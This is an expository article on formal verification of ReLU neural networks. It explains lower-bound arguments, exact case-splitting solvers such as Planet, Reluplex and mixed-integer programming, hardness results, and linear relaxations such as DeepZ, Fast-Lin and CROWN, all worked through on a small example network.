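# Proving neural network properties with linear lower bounds instead of case splitting

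## The question a verifier answers, and why a lower bound can answer it

Neural network verification proves mathematically that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given set. Testing cannot do this, because it runs the network on a finite sample and the set usually contains infinitely many inputs. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) divides verification techniques into two families. Constraint-based verifiers encode the network exactly as a system of constraints and search for an input that violates the property. Abstraction-based verifiers compute with an enclosure, a set that contains all the values the neurons could take. The enclosure is larger than the exact set of values but much easier to handle, and it yields a proven lower bound on the network's output, which is often enough to prove the property.

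### Networks, regions and properties

A feed-forward network computes its output layer by layer. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and adds a constant, its bias, to get a value z. A hidden neuron then applies a fixed nonlinear function to z. A very common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The neuron is "on" when z is positive and "off" when it is not, and these on/off cases make exact verification slow. Output neurons usually have no ReLU. An image classifier outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score.

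Albarghouthi points out that nobody can write down mathematically what it means to recognise a cat, so verifiers prove narrower properties. A property consists of an input region and a requirement on the output. For a greyscale picture of a handwritten digit, stored as 784 brightness values between 0 and 1, the region might be every image in which each pixel is within 0.1 of its original value, which is a box in 784 dimensions. The requirement might be that the predicted digit stays the same throughout the box, a property called local robustness.

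The region can also be a set of sensor readings. One much-studied family of networks scores each manoeuvre an aircraft could make to avoid a collision and recommends the one with the lowest score. Albarghouthi gives a property of these networks: if the intruding aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and flying at 60 feet per second or less, and the network's own aircraft is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more, then the score for doing nothing must be below 1,500. These networks are tiny, with five inputs and 300 neurons. Even so, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 186 problems about them among the benchmarks of the field's annual contest.

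A proof applies only to inputs in the region. Choosing regions and requirements that matter is a separate problem, which some, including Albarghouthi, think is harder than verification.

### From a property to one number

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, put every property into one canonical form. If the requirement is a linear inequality on the outputs, they append one more layer with a single output neuron, whose weights and bias encode the inequality. The enlarged network then outputs one number, and the sign of that number shows whether the input respects the requirement. For the aircraft, the new neuron gives the "do nothing" score a weight of −1, ignores the other scores and has a bias of 1,500:

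f(x) = 1500 − (score for doing nothing at x).

This f is the objective. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) state the verification problem as proving that f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in the region. Bunel and colleagues require f(x) > 0 instead. The two versions differ only for inputs exactly on the boundary, such as those for which two classes tie.

Verifying that a classifier is robust requires one objective for each wrong class. The objective is the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong one. A classifier for the ten digits therefore has nine margins. The prediction stays correct over the whole region if no margin drops below zero anywhere in it (again leaving ties aside). Building a margin into the network adds almost no computation, because the last layer computes each score as a weighted sum. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification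 for Neural Networks* (2026) subtracts the wrong class's last-layer weights and bias from those of the correct class, which leaves a network whose single output is the margin. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) does the same for all classes at once with an extra layer.

Subtracting the scores before bounding them can give a tighter bound on the margin between two classes than bounding each score separately. Suppose that over some region the correct class scores between 3 and 6 and a rival scores between 2 and 5, and that the two scores rise and fall together, so the correct class always leads by exactly 1. The two ranges alone guarantee only a margin of at least −2, because they allow the correct class to score 3 while the rival scores 5. That combination never occurs, and a bound on the margin itself can take the shared movement into account.

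Each margin then gets its own lower bound, and all the bounds must be at least 0 to prove robustness. The margins can be bounded separately, even if they reach their lowest values at different inputs, because the requirement joins them with "and". If eight of nine bounds are at least 0 and the ninth is negative, robustness remains unproved, but none of those eight digits can score higher than the correct one anywhere in the box, so only the ninth needs more work. Requirements that contain "or" are harder to split into separate bounds.

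### Why a lower bound is enough

Let f* be the smallest value that f takes on the region. The property holds exactly when f* is at least 0. Computing f* for ReLU networks is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time for every instance.

Verification can make do with less. Suppose some procedure returns a number lb together with a guarantee that f(x) never falls below lb anywhere in the region. If lb turns out to be 0 or more, then

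0 ≤ lb ≤ f(x) for every x in the region.

A violating input would need f(x) < 0, which the line above rules out. This proves the property for all of the infinitely many inputs at once.

The argument does not depend on which neurons are on or off. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) accordingly describes abstraction as a way to avoid the case splitting that slows down constraint-based verifiers. It also does not matter how the procedure computed lb, provided the guarantee is true, and lb need not be close to f*. If the true minimum is 3, a lower bound of 0.2 proves the property as firmly as a lower bound of 3. The exact minimum would also show by how much the property holds, as Bunel and colleagues note, but a yes-or-no question does not require this.

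A negative lb does not settle whether the property holds. If lb = −1, the true minimum might be 3, in which case the property is true but the enclosure is too loose to show it, or it might be −0.5, in which case the property is false. Both are consistent with f(x) ≥ −1. For the same network and region, a coarse enclosure can give −1 and a finer one 0.4, so a negative result may reflect only the method used. Zhou and colleagues class such a problem as unknown until someone either refines the bound or finds a counterexample.

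Testing gives an upper bound on the minimum f*. Running the network on one input x0 from the region gives f(x0), and f* ≤ f(x0) because f* is the minimum. If f(x0) is negative, x0 violates the property. If it is positive, some other input may still violate it. More tests can bring the smallest observed value closer to f*, but they don't give a lower bound on f*.

An adversarial attack searches for a violation by starting from some input in the region and using the network's gradient to repeatedly adjust it in the direction that lowers f. Attacks find violations that random sampling would miss, but a failed attack, like any other test that finds no violation, doesn't prove that none exists. Bunel and colleagues quote Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs", and stress that a verifier must show that no counterexample can exist, "not simply that none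 could be found".

*SoundnessBench* (2024) uses this gap to catch faulty verifiers. Its developers planted 206 counterexamples in 26 networks by training the networks to misclassify chosen inputs while classifying most other inputs correctly and robustly, so that attacks would not easily find the errors. Treating a failed attack on these networks as a proof would therefore give a wrong result, which the developers can demonstrate with the planted counterexamples.

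A lower bound and a test result together give an interval that contains f*. The property is true if the whole interval lies at or above zero and false if the whole interval lies below zero. If lb is negative and every test so far has given a positive value, the interval contains zero and the property is still undecided.

### Three verdicts, and what makes them trustworthy

A verifier returns one of three verdicts: proved, violated (with a counterexample), or unknown. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) call them "holds", "violated" and "unknown" in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*. Competition files use "unsat" (unsatisfiable) for proved and "sat" for violated, because a specification file states the conditions for a counterexample, and "unsat" means that no input meets them.

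Anyone can check a counterexample by confirming that it lies in the region and running the network on it, but a claim of proof has no single input to run. When tools in the 2026 competition disagreed, the organisers put the burden of proof on the tool that reported a violation and evaluated its counterexample in a fixed software environment. A correct verdict, whether proof or violation, earned 10 points, an incorrect one lost 150, and "unknown" scored zero. Guessing therefore beats answering "unknown" on average only if the guess is right more than about 94% of the time.

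SuperSimple, an entrant that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen wrote as a baseline, reaches all three verdicts with a simple procedure that never splits the problem into cases. It first attacks the network to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes a lower bound. If that bound doesn't prove the property, it tries an optimised version of the same bound, and returns "unknown" if that also fails. Ladner and colleagues report that SuperSimple settled 1,551 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,007 as violated and 544 as proved. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the same sort of bound with splitting and other refinements. It settled 3,164 problems, 1,182 as violated and 1,982 as proved.

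The baseline found most of the violations that the winner found, but only slightly more than a quarter as many proofs. That fraction probably understates what a bound can do without splitting. The organisers count SuperSimple as taking part in 17 benchmarks and the winner in 24, and the designers of several image benchmarks had removed the problems that a basic bound can prove.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if it settles every property, given enough time. Usage varies a little. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier to produce only genuine counterexamples, which Liu and colleagues treat as part of completeness.

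A verifier that computes one lower bound and stops is sound, provided the bound is valid. It is incomplete because the bound may be negative even when the property is true, and the verifier must then return "unknown". Liu and colleagues warn against reporting "violated" merely because an enclosure of the possible outputs extends outside the permitted set, because the part outside may contain no output that the network can produce.

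Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. Completeness guarantees an answer only if the verifier has unlimited time, and real runs have a time limit. Kaulen gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness properties across six image classifiers, and it timed out on 2,994 of them. A timeout leaves the user without an answer, just as an inconclusive bound does.

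SobolBox, another 2026 entrant, is unsound by design. It samples the region, searches around the most extreme outputs it finds, and reports "unsat" if the range of outputs it has seen contains no violation. Because that range comes from tests, it may be narrower than the true range but never wider. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers credited the tool with 204 "unsat" results and recorded only two incorrect results for it overall, but none of the 204 came with a proven lower bound on f.

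### A network small enough to follow by hand

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer illustrate their verifier on a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output:

x3 = ReLU(−0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1)

x4 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

x5 = −x3 + x4 − 1

The input region is the rectangle with x1 between −1 and 1 and x2 between −2 and 2, and the property is that x5 ≤ 0 everywhere in it. To put this into the standard form, flip the sign of the output:

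f = −x5 = x3 − x4 + 1.

The property holds exactly when f is at least 0 on the whole rectangle.

At the corner x1 = −1, x2 = 2, the weighted sum going into x3 is 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5, so that neuron is on and x3 = 2.5. The sum going into x4 is −1 + 2 − 1 = 0, so x4 = 0. The output is x5 = −3.5, matching the value Duong and colleagues compute, and f = 3.5. They use this input to refute the opposite property, that x5 > 0 throughout the rectangle, since one counterexample is enough. The same evaluation doesn't prove that x5 ≤ 0 throughout the rectangle, because it checks only one point.

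The corner x1 = 1, x2 = 2 comes closer to a violation. There x3 = −0.5 + 1 + 1 = 1.5 and x4 = 1 + 2 − 1 = 2, so x5 = −0.5 and f = 0.5. The minimum of f over the rectangle is at most 0.5, so no valid lower bound can exceed 0.5. The later sections bound the same f over the same rectangle, and a method proves the property without splitting if its lb is between 0 and 0.5 inclusive.

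## To 2017: exact solvers that split on ReLUs

The constraint-based verifiers of 2017 used exact solvers, which return either an input x in the region with f(x) < 0 or a proof that none exists.

Most of a network causes such a solver no trouble. Weighted sums are linear equations, and there are polynomial-time algorithms for linear programming, the task of minimising a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. The ReLUs are the exception. For a neuron with input z and output y, the equation y = max(0, z) means

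(z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z ≥ 0 and y = z).

Each side of the "or" is linear, but a linear program cannot express the "or" itself, so the solver must treat the two sides as separate subproblems. This is called case splitting. Once the solver has chosen a side for every neuron, f is a linear function of the input, and solving one linear program either gives the minimum of f for that combination of sides or shows that no input produces it.

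With n neurons there are 2^n combinations of on and off. Ten neurons give 1,024 linear programs, and 300 neurons give about 2 × 10^90. Usually fewer combinations need checking, because many neurons cannot switch within the region. A solver can check this by computing pre-activation bounds, which are a lower bound l and an upper bound u on z that hold for every input in the region. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always on, and if u is at most 0, it is always off. Only the unstable neurons, with l below 0 and u above 0, need splitting.

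### The example network, case by case

Both hidden neurons of the example network are unstable because, over the rectangle, the input to x3 ranges from −0.5 to 2.5 and the input to x4 from −4 to 2. Splitting on both neurons gives four cases for f = x3 − x4 + 1.

If both neurons are on, each equals its weighted sum, and

f = (−0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1) − (x1 + x2 − 1) + 1 = −1.5x1 − 0.5x2 + 3.

Both coefficients are negative, so f is smallest where x1 and x2 are largest. At the corner (1, 2), f equals −1.5 − 1 + 3 = 0.5. Both neurons are on at that corner, so 0.5 is the minimum for this case.

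If x4 is off, f = x3 + 1. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so f is at least 1 whether x3 is on or off, which settles two more cases.

The remaining combination, x3 off and x4 on, cannot occur. x3 is off only if x2 ≤ x1 − 2, and x4 is on only if x2 ≥ 1 − x1. Both can hold only if x1 ≥ 1.5, but the rectangle ends at x1 = 1. When Duong and colleagues ran their own solver on this network, it derived x3 ≥ 0.5 as soon as x4 was on, so it never had to try this case.

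The true minimum f* is therefore 0.5, and the property x5 ≤ 0 holds. The test at (1, 2) had already shown that f* is at most 0.5, but proving that f* is no lower required all four cases.

### Planet: a SAT solver chooses, a linear program checks

Larger networks have too many combinations to check one by one, so practical solvers try to discard many at a time. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) introduced Planet, a verifier that divides this work between two programs. A SAT solver, which searches for true/false values that satisfy a logical formula, chooses which neurons are on or off. A linear programming solver checks whether the choices so far are compatible with a violation of the property.

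Planet runs this check before the SAT solver makes its next choice. Planet replaces each undecided neuron with a linear relaxation, which allows everything the real neuron can do and somewhat more. If this looser problem has no solution, no choice for the undecided neurons can produce a violation. With 10 of 100 ReLUs decided, one such result would eliminate 2^90 combinations. If the SAT solver decides every neuron and the linear program has a solution, that solution is a real counterexample, because no relaxation remains.

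After a failed check, Planet adds a clause to the formula that forbids the combination. Shorter clauses exclude more combinations. A clause about three ReLUs excludes an eighth of them, while a clause about ten excludes about a thousandth. To find a short clause, Planet first loosens all the on/off constraints and measures how much each is violated. It then restores them one by one, starting with the most violated, until the problem becomes infeasible. Only the neurons whose constraints it has restored go into the clause. Planet also propagates bounds through the network after each choice, which can settle other neurons without a further split. It has no heuristic of its own for choosing which neuron to split next, a weakness Bunel and colleagues point out.

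Ehlers tested Planet on 500 problems about a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. The general-purpose solvers Gurobi and Yices were too slow to be practical on these problems until Ehlers added Planet's linear relaxation to their constraints. With the relaxation, Gurobi was slightly faster than Planet on most of the problems, which shows that much of Planet's advantage came from the relaxation.

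A second test used a network that classifies handwritten digits, with 18 ReLUs and 48 max-pooling neurons. Each max-pooling neuron outputs the largest of 16 values, so it has 16 cases instead of two. The network therefore has 16^48 × 2^18 = 2^210 combinations (Ehlers gives 2^162, apparently a slip in the multiplication). Planet proved in under two minutes that the network never classifies a particular 3 as a 4 when the pixels away from the border vary by up to 8% of the brightness range. At 12%, it had produced no answer after four hours.

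### Reluplex: splitting only on demand

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) postpones the choice between on and off for each neuron. It builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs that starts from values violating some constraints and repairs them step by step. Reluplex stores each neuron's z and y as separate variables and temporarily allows them to violate y = max(0, z). It first repairs variables that lie outside their bounds. Then it picks a neuron that violates the equation and changes either y or z so that it holds. This may break another constraint, which the algorithm then repairs. Reluplex splits on a neuron only after it has needed five repairs.

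The search can end without any splits. Katz and colleagues give the example of a network with two ReLUs whose output always equals its input. Given the task of finding an input between 0 and 1 that produces an output of at least 0.5, Reluplex finds 0.5 through repairs alone. On larger problems it also tightens the bounds on each variable as it searches, and Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs settled whether each of the others was on or off.

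Their main test was ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks the previous section described. Its developers had stored the system's advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a size that was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. They were exploring replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five outputs and a total of 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

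Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight easy problems that each had a solution, with a limit of four hours per problem. Reluplex solved all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds. CVC4 and Z3 solved none, while Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi solved three, each in about a second, and timed out on the other five. Its logs showed that those five were the problems on which it could not avoid case splitting.

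They then checked ten safety properties. The table shows half of them.

| Property | Result | Total time | Case splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for doing nothing stays below a threshold | proved for 41 networks, 4 timeouts | 110 hours for the 41 proofs | 1,522,384 |
| Intruder directly ahead: never advise "clear of conflict" (first scenario) | proved for 42 networks | 7.8 hours | 52,080 |
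| The same requirement (second scenario) | proved for 42 networks | 3.5 hours | 23,940 |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: advise "strong right" | proved for 1 network | 5.4 hours | 58,914 |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": advise "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | violated by 1 network | 11.1 hours | 116,697 |

The counterexample in the last row confirmed a disagreement between the network and the original table that simulations had also shown. The slowest proof for a single network, of a property not in the table, took 50 hours and more than half a million splits. These counts are tiny next to 2^300, so Reluplex discarded nearly all combinations without checking them individually. Even so, the proofs in the first row averaged more than two and a half hours per network, and these networks were small even for the time.

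The size of the region mattered as much as the size of the network. At one test input, Reluplex needed 6 seconds to prove that the advice stayed the same when each input varied by up to 0.01. It needed 22 minutes for variations of up to 0.05 and about four hours for variations of up to 0.1. A larger region generally leaves more neurons unstable.

### One binary variable per unstable neuron

The disjunction can also go to a mixed-integer solver, a general optimisation program that accepts linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, gave each unstable ReLU a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

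y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 0 turns the third inequality into y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and the second forces z ≤ 0. Setting a = 1 turns the fourth into y ≤ z, so y = z, and the first forces z ≥ 0. These are the off and on cases. Stable neurons need no binary variable because their output is either always 0 or always z.

A mixed-integer solver starts by letting every a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem an ordinary linear program. For each ReLU, this gives the same relaxation that Ehlers used. If that does not settle the question, the solver picks an a, tries 0 and 1 separately, and repeats. The worst case is still 2^n linear programs for n unstable neurons, but good values of l and u reduce n and make each linear program tighter. Tjeng and colleagues therefore worked on the bounds before starting the search. They computed rough bounds with interval arithmetic,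 which adds up the lowest and highest possible contributions to each sum, and solved linear programs for better ones only where a neuron still seemed unstable.

This worked well on some networks. On one robustly trained digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, the verifier took an average of 3.5 seconds per test image, and for every image it either found a misclassified variation that changed each pixel by at most 0.1 or proved that none existed. It found one for 4.38% of the images, while a strong attack had found one for only 4.11%. The median search tree had no nodes, so at least half of the images needed no case splitting.

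The number of unstable neurons predicted running time much better than network size did. The classifier just described averaged 121 unstable ReLUs per image. Another, with the same architecture but different training, averaged 546 and took 136 seconds per image. The bounds also ruled out fewer wrong classes in advance for the second network, which probably accounts for part of the difference. A network with 48,064 ReLUs, ten times as many, took 46 seconds per image because only 312 of them were unstable on average.

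Tjeng and colleagues report that their verifier was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that alters a digit's classification. They took the Reluplex times from another group's paper, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

### Why no exact method is fast on every network

Better search strategies and bounds help on many networks, but no exact verifier can run in polynomial time on all of them unless P = NP. Katz and colleagues argued this by translating 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into a question about a network. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause in a formula true, where each clause has a form such as "A or B or not C".

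The translation uses 1 for true and 0 for false, and computes the value of each clause with one ReLU. For the clause above it is

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)).

If at least one part of the clause is true, the ReLU receives 0 or less and the clause gets 1. If all three are false, the ReLU outputs 1 and the clause gets 0. The output neuron adds up the clause values, so with m clauses the output reaches m exactly when all of them are true. A verifier that can decide whether the output ever reaches m can therefore solve 3-SAT.

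The argument needs inputs that are exactly or nearly 0 or 1, whereas a verifier's input region is normally a box that also contains the values in between. With every input at 0.5, each clause gets the value 1 and any formula looks satisfiable. Katz and colleagues added two ReLUs per input to exclude such values, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, showed that these let 0.5 through. Their replacement computes

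ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2

and requires the result to be 0, which happens only at x = 0 and x = 1. With this repair the proof works, and Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the claim, that the problem is in NP. This requires every violation to have a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Katz and colleagues had proposed the violating input itself, but did not show that it could always be written with few enough digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the pattern of which ReLUs are on and off, from which a linear program can find a violating input. Exact verification therefore takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, so the difficulty lies in choosing the pattern.

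*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that no exact verifier has a polynomial expected running time on every network whose weights and biases have all been perturbed by small random noise, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems in polynomial time. This partly answers the objection that NP-hardness concerns only the worst case, which might depend on precisely chosen weights that no trained network would have. The theorem does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and the results of Tjeng and colleagues show that some are easy.

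P ≠ NP would rule out polynomial time, but it would not by itself make exponential time necessary. Claims that exponential time is necessary relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2^(cn) in the worst case. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) used it in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* to argue that one brute-force method is essentially optimal. The method checks every region of input space in which no neuron switches, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs and layers.

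The hypothesis is false. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm and a proof formalised in the proof language Lean. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm without human input. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler refutation. The lower bounds on running time that Froese and colleagues derived from the hypothesis are now unsupported, although they could still be true. Their NP-hardness results and the proof by Sälzer and Lange do not depend on the hypothesis.

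No one appears to have shown that the new algorithms affect practical verifiers, and the algorithms give little reason to expect an effect soon. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that OpenAI's algorithm replaces the n in the exponent of 2^n with a constant multiple of n·log log n/√(log n). For a million variables, with base-2 logarithms, that expression is still about 0.97n before it is multiplied by the constant, which is unknown. Fortnow adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Verification probably has the same problem, since translating it into 3-SAT would mean expressing the arithmetic on the network's weights in true/false variables.

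### Splitting as the bottleneck

Duong and colleagues call disjunctive splitting "the performance bottleneck of constraint-based DNN verifiers". Each disjunction can double the number of combinations to consider, and a general-purpose solver's logical formula contains all of them. Planet and Reluplex moved the disjunctions into the part of the solver that handles arithmetic and split on demand. Duong and colleagues say this works to an extent but scales poorly to large networks and gives up the benefits of learning clauses from failed choices. The last criticism doesn't seem to fit Planet, which does learn such clauses, but the measurements are consistent with splitting being the bottleneck. Gurobi failed on the aircraft networks only when it had to split, and the mixed-integer verifier slowed down as the number of unstable neurons rose.

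## 2018 to 2019: two lines per neuron and one bound

Interval arithmetic can bound f without splitting any neuron into cases. Tjeng and colleagues used it for rough pre-activation bounds, but the same additions can continue all the way to the output. In the example network, the input to x3 lies between −0.5 and 2.5 and the input to x4 between −4 and 2. Applying the ReLU to the ends of each range puts x3 between 0 and 2.5 and x4 between 0 and 2. Since f = x3 − x4 + 1, the smallest x3 and the largest x4 together give

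lb = 0 − 2 + 1 = −1.

This bound is valid, but it is 1.5 below the true minimum of 0.5 and does not prove the property. It combines x3 = 0 with x4 = 2, which never occur together, because x4 reaches 2 only at the corner (1, 2), where x3 is 1.5. Both neurons depend on x1 and x2, but an interval gives only the range of a neuron's value, not which inputs change it. The loss of precision grows in deeper networks because each layer's ranges are computed from ranges that are already too wide.

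Between 2017 and 2019, several groups found ways to keep track of these shared inputs without too much computation. Some started from program analysis and others from linear programming, but their methods were closely related. The main ones enclose every unstable ReLU between two straight lines and then compute a single bound for the whole network.

### Zonotopes

*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) applies abstract interpretation, an established technique for proving properties of programs, to neural networks. The technique gives each operation in a program a rule that turns an enclosure of its possible inputs into an enclosure of its possible outputs. Applying the rules in order gives an enclosure of everything the program can output. In AI2 the operations are the layers of a network, and the main enclosure is a shape called a zonotope. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle,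 Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) presents a more recent verifier based on abstract interpretation.

A zonotope describes each value in the network as a constant plus multiples of "noise symbols", which can each take any value from −1 to 1. In the example network, x1 = e1 and x2 = 2e2. The inputs to the two hidden neurons are then

z3 = 1 − 0.5e1 + e2

z4 = −1 + e1 + 2e2.

The calculation is exact so far, because a weighted sum of such expressions is another expression of the same kind. Both lines contain the symbols e1 and e2, so the zonotope keeps the connection between the neurons, which the intervals lost.

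An unstable ReLU has no exact expression of this kind. AI2 handled it with a general-purpose operation that was slow and imprecise, according to Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*. Their own verifier, DeepZ, encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines and uses a new noise symbol for the position between them. For a neuron with input z between l and u, the output is

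y = s·z + t + t·e_new, where s = u/(u − l) and t = −u·l/(2(u − l)).

Of all pairs of parallel lines that enclose the ReLU, Singh and colleagues showed that the pair with slope s encloses the smallest area. In the example, s is 5/6 and t is 5/24 for x3, and s is 1/3 and t is 2/3 for x4. Putting both expressions into f gives

f = 41/24 − (3/4)e1 + (1/6)e2 + (5/24)e3 − (2/3)e4.

Setting each symbol to −1 or 1, whichever makes f smaller, subtracts 43/24 from the constant. The resulting bound is −1/12, which is much better than −1 but not quite enough to prove the property.

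### Replacing a ReLU with two lines

The other methods of this period use no noise symbols and work with the inequalities directly. For an unstable neuron with input z and output y = max(0, z), they use

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) (upper line)

y ≥ αz, for some fixed α between 0 and 1 (lower line).

Both inequalities hold for every z between l and u. If z < 0, then y = 0, the lower line is at most 0, and the upper line is at least 0 because z ≥ l. If z ≥ 0, then y = z. The lower line is at most z because α ≤ 1, and the upper line is at least z because z(u − l) ≤ u(z − l) simplifies to z ≤ u. Stable neurons need no approximation.

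The upper line is the tightest possible because it touches the ReLU at both ends of the range. The slope α of the lower line can be chosen freely, and the methods differ mainly in how they set it.

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, started from the linear program that minimises f with every unstable ReLU replaced by Ehlers's triangle relaxation. Solving that program for every image and every wrong class was too slow. Every linear program has a dual, a second problem in which any permitted solution, even a poor one, gives a valid lower bound on the minimum of the first. They showed that one backward pass through the network, much like the pass that computes gradients during training, produces a permitted solution. This solution has one free number between 0 and 1 for each unstable neuron, which they fixed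 at u/(u − l), the slope of the upper line.

In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) arrived at the same procedure by inserting the two lines directly, and named it Fast-Lin. They chose parallel lines for speed. With equal slopes, the upper and lower bounds on a neuron differ only in their constants, so the program computes the coefficients once.

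*Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) introduced Neurify, which also uses parallel lines. ReluVal, an earlier verifier from the same group, described each neuron by linear expressions in the network's inputs, but went back to a plain interval at every unstable neuron. Neurify keeps the expressions and applies the two lines to them. Wang and colleagues report that this removed on average about 60% more of the overestimation than ReluVal's expressions did. They justify the lines' slope by showing that it minimises the largest vertical gap between the lines and the ReLU.

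CROWN, introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), allows the two lines to have different slopes. It sets the lower line's slope α to 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the ReLU and a lower line through the origin. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepPoly, which was developed from abstract interpretation and uses essentially the same rule. DeepPoly added support for convolutional and max-pooling layers and accounted for rounding error.

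### Backward substitution

Suppose f is a linear expression in the outputs of the last hidden layer:

f = d + c1·y1 + c2·y2 + …

A lower bound on f needs a lower bound on each term. If the coefficient c is positive, the term is smallest when y is smallest, so the lower line replaces y. If c is negative, the term is smallest when y is largest, so the upper line replaces it:

c·y ≥ c·αz if c ≥ 0

c·y ≥ c·u(z − l)/(u − l) if c < 0.

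The result is a linear expression in the neurons' inputs z. Each z is exactly a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a bias, so the next step is to insert that sum and collect the terms. This gives an expression of the same form as the original one, but one layer closer to the input. Repeating the two steps eventually leaves only the network's inputs:

f(x) ≥ a1·x1 + a2·x2 + … + d′.

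Collecting the terms before choosing lines preserves information about shared inputs. A neuron may raise f through one later neuron and lower it through another, so the two effects partly cancel. Singh and colleagues give the example of a network whose outputs are x9 + x10 + 1 and x10. DeepPoly's ranges for the outputs are 1 to 5.5 and 0 to 2, and the ranges alone guarantee only that the first output minus the second is at least −1. Subtracting the expressions removes x10 and leaves x9 + 1, which is at least 1 because x9 is the output of a ReLU.

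The last step is to minimise the linear expression over the input region. For a box this takes one pass over the coefficients: each input goes to the lower end of its range if its coefficient is positive and to the upper end if it is negative. If the box contains every input within ε of a given image x0 in each pixel, the minimum is

lb = a·x0 + d′ − ε(|a1| + |a2| + …),

where a·x0 is the sum of each coefficient times the corresponding pixel. Similar formulas exist for other norm balls, which are regions that limit the overall size of a change instead of the change in each pixel. If the p-norm of the change is at most ε, the last term becomes ε times the q-norm of the coefficients, with 1/p + 1/q = 1. For ordinary Euclidean distance, p and q are both 2 and the term is ε times the length of the vector a. None of this requires an optimisation solver.

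### The example network again

In f = x3 − x4 + 1, x3 has a positive coefficient and x4 a negative one. The lower line therefore replaces x3 and the upper line replaces x4. The input to x4 is x1 + x2 − 1, with l = −4 and u = 2, so its upper line is

2(x1 + x2 − 1 + 4)/6 = (x1 + x2)/3 + 1.

The constant 1 cancels the 1 in f, which leaves

f ≥ α(−0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1) − (x1 + x2)/3.

For x3, l = −0.5 and u = 2.5, so the parallel-line methods use α = 2.5/3 = 5/6. The bound becomes

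f ≥ 5/6 − (3/4)x1 + (1/12)x2.

The right-hand side is smallest at x1 = 1 and x2 = −2, where it equals −1/12. DeepZ's rule gave the same number, and Singh and colleagues note that DeepZ and Fast-Lin have the same precision on all fully connected ReLU networks.

CROWN and DeepPoly choose α = 1, because 2.5 is larger than 0.5. This gives

f ≥ 1 − (5/6)x1 + (1/6)x2,

whose minimum, at the same corner, is −1/6. The bound has become worse even though the two lines now enclose an area of 0.75 instead of 1.25.

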